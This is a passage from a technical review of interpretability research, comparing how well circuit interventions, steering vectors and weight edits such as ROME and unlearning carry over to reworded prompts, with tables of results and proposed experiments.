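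The result is good evidence for the modest version of Wu and colleagues' claim, that success on known phrasings doesn't guarantee success on a new one. For the other ten kinds of sentence, the circuit's sufficiency was at least 78% when swapping within a type, so there was no obvious sign that adding "often" would halve the effect.

### How far the success might extend

Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand. They took the highest-ranked neurons from an automatic scoring method, added a few they had identified in other ways, and removed three of the 21 candidates for making little difference. They acknowledge that this involved several judgement calls. Still, the remaining eighteen neurons all rank among the top 35 under two automatic scoring methods, so the hand selection probably doesn't account for most of the success.

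The choice of positions is a bigger obstacle to practical use. Each neuron in the circuit is tied to a particular word, either the subject or the last word before the verb, so intervening on a new sentence requires finding its subject first. That is easy in a template but would require a reliable parser in ordinary use, and a parsing error could make the intervention fail even if the circuit were right.

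The necessity figures rely on averages from the new sentences, so the sufficiency figures, which use no averages, are better evidence for transfer.

Pythia-1B may also be an unusually easy model to control in this way. Yao and colleagues score each head by its necessity or its sufficiency, whichever is lower. In Pythia-1B, the main head scores 67% and the next one 14%. Across ten copies of the smaller Pythia-410M, trained with different random seeds, the main head's score at the end of training ranged from 32% to 88%. A change to one head should transfer well when most of the information passes through that head on every template, but less well when the information is spread across several heads in proportions that vary with the phrasing. Yao and colleagues tested transfer between templates only in Pythia-1B.

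### Why the results are compatible

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect transfer:

| | Wu and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1B |
| Circuit | 712 or 754 edges | 18 neurons and one head |
| Prompts used in the search | One pair per circuit | 400 pairs |
| Selection | Automatic | Partly by hand |
| Where the circuit applies | Every token | The subject and the last word |
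| Rest of the model | Fixed at corrupted values | Free to respond |
| Test on new phrasing | One prompt for each circuit | Between 32 and 192 pairs per set |

The treatment of the rest of the model could by itself explain a large difference. Suppose a head carries number information, and swapping its output would change the verb's gap by 4, out of a total of 6 between the singular and plural sentences. Of that change, 1 travels along the circuit's edges and 3 along other edges. For the same head, prompt and computation, swapping the head in a running model gives a sufficiency of 4/6, or 67%, while a faithfulness test that lets the change travel only along the circuit's edges gives 1/6, or 17%.

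*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a difference of this kind between its edge-level and source-level tests. Similarly, the circuit from prompt 93 could score badly on prompt 858 and still contain a head that would control the verb there, or it could score badly and give no control over the verb either. Wu and colleagues' test can't distinguish these cases.

In Pythia-1B, one set of components has a large effect across several templates, but each template may also use components of its own. Yao and colleagues didn't search for a separate circuit on relative clauses or simple sentences, and such a search might have found other neurons as well. Their results therefore don't refute the premise that models use different circuits for different templates. They weaken that premise less than they weaken the inference that interventions will fail when circuits differ.

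The evidence from Pythia-1B should count for more on the question of steering, because it comes from interventions on hundreds of sentence pairs, while the evidence from GPT-2 small comes from one pair of prompts and a test of something other than steering. But the Pythia-1B evidence covers few of the structures in Wu and colleagues' list, and the two clear failures suggest that wider coverage would reveal more failures.

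### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would apply both kinds of test to the same circuits. Researchers could find a circuit in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-1B for each of the fifteen agreement frames, using several hundred prompts per frame. They would repeat each search on fresh prompts from the same frame to see how much the circuits vary even when the frame doesn't change. They would then test every circuit on the other fourteen frames, which gives 210 combinations per model.

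For the faithfulness test, they could follow Rai and colleagues and compare each transferred circuit with the target frame's own circuit. They should also publish the corrupted-prompt scores, which would prevent ambiguity like that around prompt 858.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, already supports this part with a transfer score for reusing a circuit on a related dataset. One built-in comparison is between ordinary IOI prompts and ones with two-sentence contexts. However, the score uses the same faithfulness ratio, so it wouldn't show whether an intervention transfers.

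For the interventions, the researchers would ablate each circuit and swap its activations while the rest of the model ran normally. They should fix every setting on the original frame, including the averages used for ablation, before running the new frame. Repeating the ablation with averages from the new frame would show how much those averages help. They could also compare changing the circuit's edges with changing the whole heads those edges come from, and intervening at every token with intervening only at the deciding noun and the last word.

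Evaluations should report results for individual prompts as well as the average, so that readers can see any prompts where the effect reverses. Testing the intervention on unrelated text would show whether it damages other abilities.

If circuits fail the faithfulness test on new frames but interventions on them still work, then differences between circuits matter little for steering. If interventions fail only when carried between frames where the deciding noun comes last and frames where it comes earlier, a researcher could find one circuit for each group and choose between them. If the failures show no clear pattern, Wu and colleagues' pessimism is justified, at least for this task.

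Because their main claim is about prediction, the researchers should also forecast each result before running the test. They could base their forecasts on the overlap between circuits, the position of the deciding noun, or how strongly the model prefers the right verb on the new frame. If interventions transferred in 90% of cases but nobody could predict which would fail, the claim would largely hold. If they transferred in only half the cases but the forecasts were nearly always right, a researcher could still know in advance where a circuit was safe to use.

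## Steering directions on rephrased prompts

Steering directions might transfer between phrasings better than circuits do, because adding a direction to the residual stream doesn't depend on finding the right circuit edges. But researchers derive the direction from sample prompts, so it may also reflect how those prompts were worded.

### Building a function vector

The most detailed evidence concerns function vectors, which Todd and others introduced in 2024. They rely on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. A function vector is meant to capture the effect of those examples, so that a researcher can reproduce that effect on a prompt without examples.

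Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, build and use one as follows:

1. They run the model on fifty prompts with examples of the task and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. They scramble the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", and insert one head's average output into that run. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. If "dirty" goes from 0.05 to 0.20, the score is 0.15.
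3. They average each head's scores over many tasks and prompts, take the few heads with the highest averages, and add up those heads' average outputs from step 1. The sum is the function vector.
4. They multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, in one layer.

This method identifies which heads matter but not which edges connect them. A simpler version takes the difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without examples, so it doesn't identify heads either.

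### Twelve tasks, eight templates each

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the simpler version across templates in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The twelve tasks include giving a word's antonym, a noun's plural and a country's capital. Each task has eight templates in four styles. The antonym templates include "The opposite of [word] is", "antonym([word]) =", "What is the antonym of [word]?" and "Antonym relation: [word] maps to".

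Nadaf built a separate vector from each template, using fifteen prompts with five worked examples each and the same fifteen prompts without examples. Nadaf then applied each vector to fifty new prompts without examples from its own template and fifty from each of the other seven. The eight templates give 56 ordered pairs of different templates per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

Steering accuracy averaged only 2 to 6 percentage points lower on other templates than on the vector's original template, depending on the model. These averages exclude tasks where steering reached 10% accuracy or less on the original template. Vectors transferred equally well within a style and between styles.

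But comparing accuracies understates the loss, because the models already got many answers right without steering. The last column below shows how much of the gain from steering remains when the vector comes from another template. The figures are for the Llama base model, and the calculation assumes that the unsteered accuracy is an average over the same eight templates.

| Task | No steering | Vector from same template | Vector from another template | Share of gain kept |
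|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 111% |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 102% |
| Colour of an object | 0.03 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 102% |
| Capital city | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 94% |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.357 | 0.340 | 91% |
| Upper case | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 | 81% |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 | 75% |
| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 | 74% |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 | 35% |

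Most tasks keep most of the gain, but translation into Spanish loses almost two thirds of it. Nadaf attributes this loss to a few templates that yield weak vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, since a weak vector should lower accuracy on its own template too.

The reported accuracies are also the best across many layers and steering strengths. Nobody can tune those settings on a template they haven't seen, so a steering vector would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

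A more serious limitation is that these vectors push the model towards an answer that the prompt already calls for. The Llama base model names the right capital on 8% of prompts without examples, but on 84% when five examples come first. It evidently encodes the capitals but, without examples, usually fails to output them within the five tokens that are scored. The vector may therefore work partly by making the model answer immediately in a single word, which would help on any template and nearly any task. Adding the plural vector to prompts about capitals would show how much of the effect this explains. Suppressing an answer that the prompt calls for may well transfer less easily to rephrased prompts.

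Nadaf's results suggest how a vector could work on several templates even if the model uses different circuits for them. The best layer for adding the vector was often early, on average between the sixth and seventh of 32 for the capitals task in the Llama base model. The vectors also don't point towards particular answers. When Nadaf converted them into token scores, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly unrelated to the task. A vector may therefore indicate which task to perform, and each template's own circuit could then use that information in later layers to produce the answer.

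The averages hide large differences between templates. On antonyms, a vector's accuracy on the template it came from ranged from 10% for "[word] has the opposite meaning of" to 92% for "Given the word [word], the antonym is". Steering almost never took a task's average accuracy below the unsteered level, but averages can also hide individual prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Nadaf cites earlier work by Tan and others, and by Braun and others, in which this happened on a substantial number of prompts.

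### Whether similar vectors transfer better

If vectors from two templates point in nearly the same direction, one might expect each to work on the other's prompts. The usual measure of this alignment is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

An earlier, smaller study by Nadaf seemed to find the opposite. Across its three tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between similarity and transfer accuracy was −0.572, but it disappeared within the individual tasks. On two of the three, steering hardly worked even on the original template. Suppose the vectors for those two tasks had similarities around 0.9 and accuracies near zero, while those for the third had similarities around 0.6 and accuracies around 0.7. Pooling them would give a strong negative correlation even if similarity made no difference within any task. This is an example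 of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data vanishes or reverses within the groups.

In the larger study, the pooled correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across the six models. Task identity explained 40 to 59% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. The correlation was occasionally substantial within single tasks, such as +0.59 for object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, but a researcher could not know in advance where to rely on it.

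Nadaf also reports thousands of cases in which very similar vectors failed to transfer. These counts can't be right as described, because Nadaf lists 6,657 such cases for the Llama base model among only 4,470 pairs of similar vectors.

According to Nadaf, a vector's accuracy on its own template predicts its accuracy on other templates much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. But these correlations appear to pool the tasks, so the objection to the −0.572 applies to them too. Plurals are easy on most templates and synonyms are hard on most, which would produce a high correlation even if the choice of template made no difference within a task. It still makes sense to check a vector on its own template, since a vector that fails there is unlikely to work elsewhere.

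Similarity between vectors is thus about as poor a guide to transfer as edge overlap was for circuits.

### When the form of the answer changes

Opiełka and colleagues made a larger change to the prompt. They studied seven relations between words, such as antonym and synonym, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation in open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and English multiple-choice prompts, which the model must answer with the letter of the right option.

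For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had similarly found that vectors from open-ended prompts in two languages grouped by relation, but those from multiple-choice prompts all clustered together regardless of relation.

When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, they found that the same heads still mattered most. However, those heads wrote something different into the residual stream when the format changed. An intervention that inserts a fixed vector can therefore fail on a new kind of prompt even if the model uses the same heads there, and comparing circuits would not reveal the problem.

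Opiełka and colleagues, who propose concept vectors as an alternative steering direction, tested steering on prompts with three examples of one relation, then two of translation from English into French, and then a new word. Without steering, the model tends to translate the word, and they wanted it to apply the first relation instead. For example, when the first relation was antonym and the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French word "salé" a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows the token whose probability rose most with each vector, and the size of the rise in percentage points.

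| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", probably the start of "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice, English | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors reproduced the form of answer that their source prompts called for, a French word in one case and a bracketed letter in the other. Switching the answer's language or format is a much bigger change than rewording "The opposite of [word] is" as a question, which probably explains why these results look so much worse than Nadaf's. Still, users often ask for answers in another language or format, so someone steering a deployed model would face both kinds of change.

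Concept vectors use different heads. Opiełka and colleagues compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and chose the heads whose outputs were most alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. The top twenty heads for each kind of vector had at most four in common in any model. Concept vectors steered more consistently across formats, but usually more weakly. They also had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

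### Steering whole responses

Those experiments score only the first word or first few words of an answer. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) steer whole responses in three chat models of 10 to 14 billion parameters. They try to make the models refuse harmless requests, write in verse, and be less sycophantic (less inclined to agree just to please the user).

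Their method, generative causal mediation, starts from pairs of prompts such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?", together with the model's response to each. They run the model on the prose prompt, replace one attention head's output with its value from the verse prompt, and calculate

score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

A high score means the head helps make the whole verse response more likely, so the researchers don't have to find a single word that marks the behaviour. They select the highest-scoring heads and, in the version that worked best overall, add the difference between each head's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt.

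For each task, they used the same fifty pairs to select the heads, build the vectors, tune the settings and run the main tests. With the best settings, this version succeeded on at least 94% of prompts in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On separate test sets, the success rate was 40 to 80% for refusal, 20 to 80% for verse and 10 to 30% for sycophancy.

The test prompts differed from the selection prompts in both form and content. Every sycophancy prompt used for selection quotes a haiku, adds "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. The test set measures whether the model goes along with opinions shared by experts. The drop could come from the new wording, the new subject, or the scoring. A steered response counted as a success only if it pointed out more flaws or suggested more improvements than the unsteered one, which suits a critique of a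 poem better than a reply to an opinion.

Token position may also matter, because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues build a separate vector for each position and add it at the same position in the new prompt. A vector built at the position of "love" or "hate" in the selection prompts could be added to an unrelated word in a prompt with a different layout. Keeping the haikus and rewording only the request would show how much of the drop is due to phrasing.

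Success on the original sycophancy prompts was also poor evidence that the method had found the right heads, because steering a random 3% of the heads could work on every prompt. For some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones.

### Differences between models

A method that transfers between templates in one model may not work at all in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and DoLa on up to 36 models from 14 families. Function vectors are added to the residual stream, while task vectors replace it at one layer with its value from a prompt that includes examples. DoLa leaves the activations unchanged and favours tokens whose final probability is higher than an earlier layer would give.

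On eleven tasks, such as antonyms and translation, Da Silva and colleagues compared steering without examples to ordinary prompting with five examples. Function vectors with the standard settings reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in 20% of model-task combinations. After an extensive search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, that share rose to 52%, but in 24% of combinations the vectors didn't reach half the five-example accuracy. Task vectors reached the 90% mark in 35% of combinations.

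Some function vectors also need more than a handful of attention heads. For the capital-city task in one Mistral model, the vector had no real effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total.

DoLa's inventors tested it only on the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models and measured how often each picked the single correct answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three.

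Da Silva and colleagues found differences between models and tasks but didn't compare different wordings of the same task, so their results are not evidence that steering fails on unseen templates. They do suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of template. Nadaf's results also suggest this. On naming the category a word belongs to, steering reached 90% accuracy in the Gemma base model and 9% in the Llama base model, even with each vector tested on its own template.

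### Directions compared with sets of edges

For short rewordings that call for the same answer, a steering direction probably depends less on the template than a set of circuit edges does. Nadaf's vectors usually kept most of their effect on a new template, whereas the agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small fall into two groups that share almost no edges.

This comparison is indirect because the two studies differ in models, tasks and what they measure. Nadaf steered a running model and counted right answers, while Wu and colleagues compared lists of edges. Yao and colleagues changed a small circuit in a running model, and the effect also transferred to most new sentence types. Some of the apparent advantage of directions may therefore come from testing them in a running model, where the change can affect the rest of the computation.

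Nadaf's templates are also easier than the agreement task in that nearly all of them name the task and contain only one word to act on, with no distractor nouns. A fairer comparison would build a direction for grammatical number from one agreement frame and test it on the other fourteen, alongside interventions on that frame's circuit. For now, there is reasonable evidence that directions still work after light rewording, but only weak evidence that they do so more reliably than interventions on a well-chosen circuit.

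## Weight edits on rephrased prompts

A weight edit is permanent, unlike an added direction, so it has to work on whatever wording users choose. Researchers have tested weight edits on paraphrases for years, mostly by editing facts. For example, they change the model so that it completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", then ask the same thing in other words.

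### How a located edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It finds where a model recalls a fact and rewrites the weights there. The search, called causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject, "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
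3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and layer. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the score for that activation.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token the MLPs mattered much more than attention, so Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a fact as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

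ROME treats the second weight matrix of one such MLP as a lookup table, in which an input vector, or key, retrieves an output vector, or value. To get the key for a subject, it averages the matrix's input at the subject's last token over fifty random opening texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". Finally, it alters the matrix so that the key k\* retrieves the value v\* with as little disturbance to other entries as possible. For any later input k, the matrix gives

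new output = old output + s × (v\* − old output for k\*)

The factor s measures how closely k matches k\*. It is 1 for an exact match and 0 for an unrelated input. If rephrasing the prompt lowers s to 0.6, the prompt gets 60% of the change.

This gives ROME an advantage over patching activations at chosen words. Yao and colleagues had to locate the subject in each sentence before they could intervene, but ROME's edit takes effect wherever the key appears. Only the subject and the words before it can affect the key, because attention can't draw on later tokens. ROME averages the key over different opening texts to account for those earlier words. Calling the Space Needle "Seattle's most famous tower" would probably produce a different key, so the edit wouldn't take effect.

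### From 96% to about half

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts with two reworded prompts for each. After an edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 96.4% of reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL and 99.1% in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Before editing, the figures were 24.7% and 18.6%.

That standard is lenient, because a new answer with 2% probability passes if the old answer has 1%. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's average lead over the old one fell from 97.9 percentage points on the edited wording to 62.7 on the reworded prompts. The paraphrases are also close to the originals. They reword the statement and put some unrelated text in front, but always keep the subject's exact name, so they mostly vary the things ROME was designed to withstand.

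A single ROME edit can't cover every rewording of a fact, even in principle. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied stricter scoring to six editing methods in three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Earlier evaluations fed the model the correct answer token by token and cut its output to the length of that answer. Yang and colleagues had the model generate its own answer and used another language model to judge it. In Llama-2-7b-chat, average success on QAEdit, their new dataset of ordinary questions, was 38.5%, against roughly 96% in earlier evaluations.

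Rephrasing didn't cause that drop, since the test questions had the same wording as the edits. Its effect shows up in a separate comparison. These are ROME's results under the stricter scoring, averaged over the three models:

| Dataset | Edited wording | Reworded | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 0.72 | 0.67 | 93% |
| QAEdit | 0.61 | 0.47 | 77% |
| CounterFact | 0.86 | 0.47 | 54% |

Edits now fail on slightly more than half of the reworded prompts in CounterFact, the dataset behind the 96.4% figure. The unrelated opening text may partly explain these failures, because it can shift the key and distract a model that has to write a full answer.

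The QAEdit share may be slightly too high. On this dataset, Yang and colleagues tested each model only on questions that it answered incorrectly before editing, but it may already have been able to answer some of them correctly when they were reworded. GRACE, another of the six methods, scored about 0.02 on the edited questions and 0.09 on the reworded ones, which is hard to explain otherwise.

GPT-4 wrote the new QAEdit questions, which are also close paraphrases. For instance, "To whom was Grete Stern married?" became "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" These results come from making one edit at a time. After 1,000 successive edits, average success fell to about 10% even when the questions were not reworded.

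### The right word for the wrong reason

An edit could pass all these paraphrase tests by making the model output "English" whenever "Darrieux" appears. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine recent methods that locate a fact and then edit it for this problem. When given "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models still tended to output "English". All nine methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. The models also tended to output "English" when the edit itself contained "not", whether or not the prompt did.

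This happens partly because "not" comes after "Darrieux", so the edited layer writes exactly the same vector at her name in both prompts, and only later layers can account for the negation. Gradient descent optimised that vector to produce "English", and nothing in the optimisation trained the model when to withhold it. Language models can handle negation poorly even without edits, so the unedited model's error rate on similar prompts helps show how much of the failure is due to the edit.

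A negated prompt also has a different meaning, so this result is evidence that an edit applies too widely, not that it fails on a paraphrase. Liu and colleagues' other test is closer to a new phrasing. They asked whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false, so that the correct response no longer contained the edited word. Every method did significantly worse on this test than when the correct answer was "English".

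Newer methods still rely on close paraphrases. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores new facts in embeddings tied to n-grams (short runs of tokens) and tests them on 4,000 held-out CounterFact paraphrases after 2,000 edits. It notes that different wordings can share n-grams, so a paraphrase not used in editing may still activate the updated embeddings. This overlap can also cause side effects. After editing, the model failed on 3.23% of the prompts about other facts that it had previously handled correctly, but on only 0.28% of those that activated no updated embedding.

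*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) claims that training a model to reason step by step about edited facts improves its results on rephrased questions. That would be an argument for changing how the model uses a fact rather than locating the fact more precisely.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J by editing each fact at each of nine layers and comparing the success of each edit with the tracing score at that layer.

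Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with higher tracing scores (correlation −0.13).

This result is less striking than it looks because ROME succeeds so often. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, with other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and when they scored edits on paraphrases. Across the methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the remaining 41.5%.

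They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 4 to the logit for "France" after "Paris is located in", and an edit to layer 6 adds 10 to the logit for "Italy". The model will answer "Italy", although layers 16 to 20 still add 4 to the logit for "France". Even if a researcher correctly identified those layers as the source of the original answer, editing them might work no better than editing layer 6.

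A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researcher found the right circuit, and the right circuit may not be the best place to edit. This is another problem for premise 2 of Wu and colleagues' argument, that an intervention works only where the model uses the circuit that was changed. Someone may be able to insert a new answer without finding the circuit that produces the old one on any template.

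Overriding is also fragile because the old fact remains in the model. A rephrased prompt that weakens the edit's effect or draws more heavily on the old fact could bring back the old answer.

Some users of ROME now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. Hase and colleagues are more cautious about their own result. They studied short factual prompts in two fairly small models and located facts only by layer. They think interpretability will probably help with editing eventually.

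### Whether a removed fact comes back

Unlearning, or removing knowledge from a trained model, is a harder test of whether a method has located a fact, because the model must no longer be able to retrieve that fact by any route. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that methods like causal tracing identify the wrong components for this purpose. On their account, early MLPs look up an athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later heads and MLPs then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing tends to pick out the extraction stage because it has a large, direct effect on the logits. But the model may extract the same information by another route when the question format changes.

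To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup mechanism and fine-tuned only those MLPs' weights. For comparison, they trained equally large sets of weights chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (the estimate that EAP is based on) or at random.

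In one experiment, they trained the models to forget that basketball players play basketball, using the prompt "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". They then asked for the sport in a multiple-choice question with four options. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport:

| Weights trained | Original wording | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 |
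| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 |

Multiple choice is a truly new format, and the first row is the clearest example of an intervention failing on one. With the original wording, the fact seemed completely gone, but the models could still use it in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions.

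The case for the lookup mechanism is less clear. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so training the whole model or all the MLPs also brought accuracy down to about chance. A score of 0.110 doesn't show more thorough forgetting than 0.196, since a model with no knowledge of the athletes would score about 0.25. The model that scored 0.110 may have learned to avoid the word "basketball". In this experiment, choosing weights by mechanism did little better than training the whole model or all the MLPs, and choosing them by their effect on the output did a lot of harm.

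The choice of which weights to edit mattered more when Guo and colleagues assigned new sports to 16 or 64 individual athletes. In the multiple-choice format, models gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after edits to the lookup MLPs than after edits anywhere else. But when they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of weights worked about equally well, perhaps because a large, uniform change is easy to learn anywhere in the model.

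They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers when causal tracing had chosen the weights to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits had targeted the lookup MLPs. After edits placed by output tracing, classifiers could still predict the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so those edits had blocked the usual route to the answer without removing the knowledge.

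Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they blame that kind of search rather than localisation in general. Their alternative needs manual analysis, and the components it picks out are large. In their breakdown for CounterFact, the lookup MLPs contain about 1.1 billion weights.

The weight edits provide evidence that activation patching alone couldn't. Patching scores a component by its effect on the answer to a particular prompt, so the highest-scoring components can be the ones most specific to that prompt's format. If earlier stages are shared between formats, intervening there should carry over better, even though the components there have lower scores.

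### Removing features from a classifier

Some interventions aim to change the information a model uses rather than the information it stores. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which are much easier for people to interpret than neurons. In its SHIFT method, a person reads through the features in a classifier's circuit and ablates those irrelevant to the task.

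They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. Its circuit contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

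| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The removal needed no examples of male nurses or female professors. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data then brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data.

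SHIFT's main step ablates activations whenever the classifier runs, so it isn't strictly a weight edit. Only the optional retraining changes weights. The test biographies were new, but they came from the same dataset and differed mainly in the mix of people. SHIFT therefore shows that an intervention on a circuit can carry over to a new combination of gender and profession in free text, but not that it can carry over to a new template.

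Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M's agreement circuits for "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars" overlapped significantly. These circuits overlapped less with those for "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers", where the noun that decides the verb is the last word. This fits the idea that the position of the deciding noun explains the two groups of circuits in GPT-2 small. It also suggests that if removing a feature works on one of the first two frames, it might work on the other.

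### Training only the circuit

Guo and colleagues trained whole layers, so a stricter test of circuits would be to find a circuit using one template, train only its weights, and measure the result on other templates. Wu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that improved a model's performance on a task by steering the circuit for that task, so the approach can work in some settings. That doesn't establish whether the improvement extends to new templates.

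Training can change the circuit itself. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) searched for circuits with EAP-IG before fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B and at ten points during it. Accuracy improved throughout fine-tuning, but the circuits were already more than 80% faithful on most tasks before it began. A circuit can therefore be faithful even when the model does the task badly, and its faithfulness is weak evidence of how much it would help to train that circuit.

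*Circuit Condensation* (2026) deliberately shrinks a circuit by training the weights so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. The same search with fixed weights found larger circuits in 29 of 32 comparisons, by an average factor of 7.4. Ordinary fine-tuning only roughly halved circuit size. A smaller circuit would be easier to edit, but the training might concentrate the behaviour only for the prompt wordings it uses and leave other pathways in place for other wordings. To check this, one could condense the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small using prompts with one name order, then delete the circuit and test the model on prompts with the other order.

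Any such experiment should include Guo and colleagues' comparisons with random weights and with the whole model. The whole-model comparison is likely to be harder to beat, since training the whole model already reduced accuracy on the forgotten sports to about chance in a format not used in training.

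## Proposed remedies

Choosing a better place to intervene helps only if the model uses some of the same components across templates and those components are worth changing. Wu and colleagues therefore ask whether training can make a model use a single circuit for a whole task. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and search for circuits differently.

### Training models with few nonzero weights

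In 2025, Gao and others trained transformers whose weights were nearly all zero and reported that the circuits for individual tasks became smaller. A weight of zero passes nothing on, so these models have fewer routes from prompt to answer. The circuits may be smaller because the model merges its circuits for different templates. If so, changing the merged circuit should affect all of those templates.

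Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on the code models that Gao and others released. They used two tasks with sixteen templates each. In the quote-matching task, a line of Python opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model must close it with the same mark. The templates include print statements, error messages and function calls. In the else-elif task, the model should follow "else" with a colon and a new line, and "elif" with a condition.

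They used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt, kept about 5.2% of the model's edges every time, and averaged the Jaccard index over pairs of prompts from different templates:

| Model | Quote matching | Else-elif |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 7.4 million | 0.307 | 0.382 |
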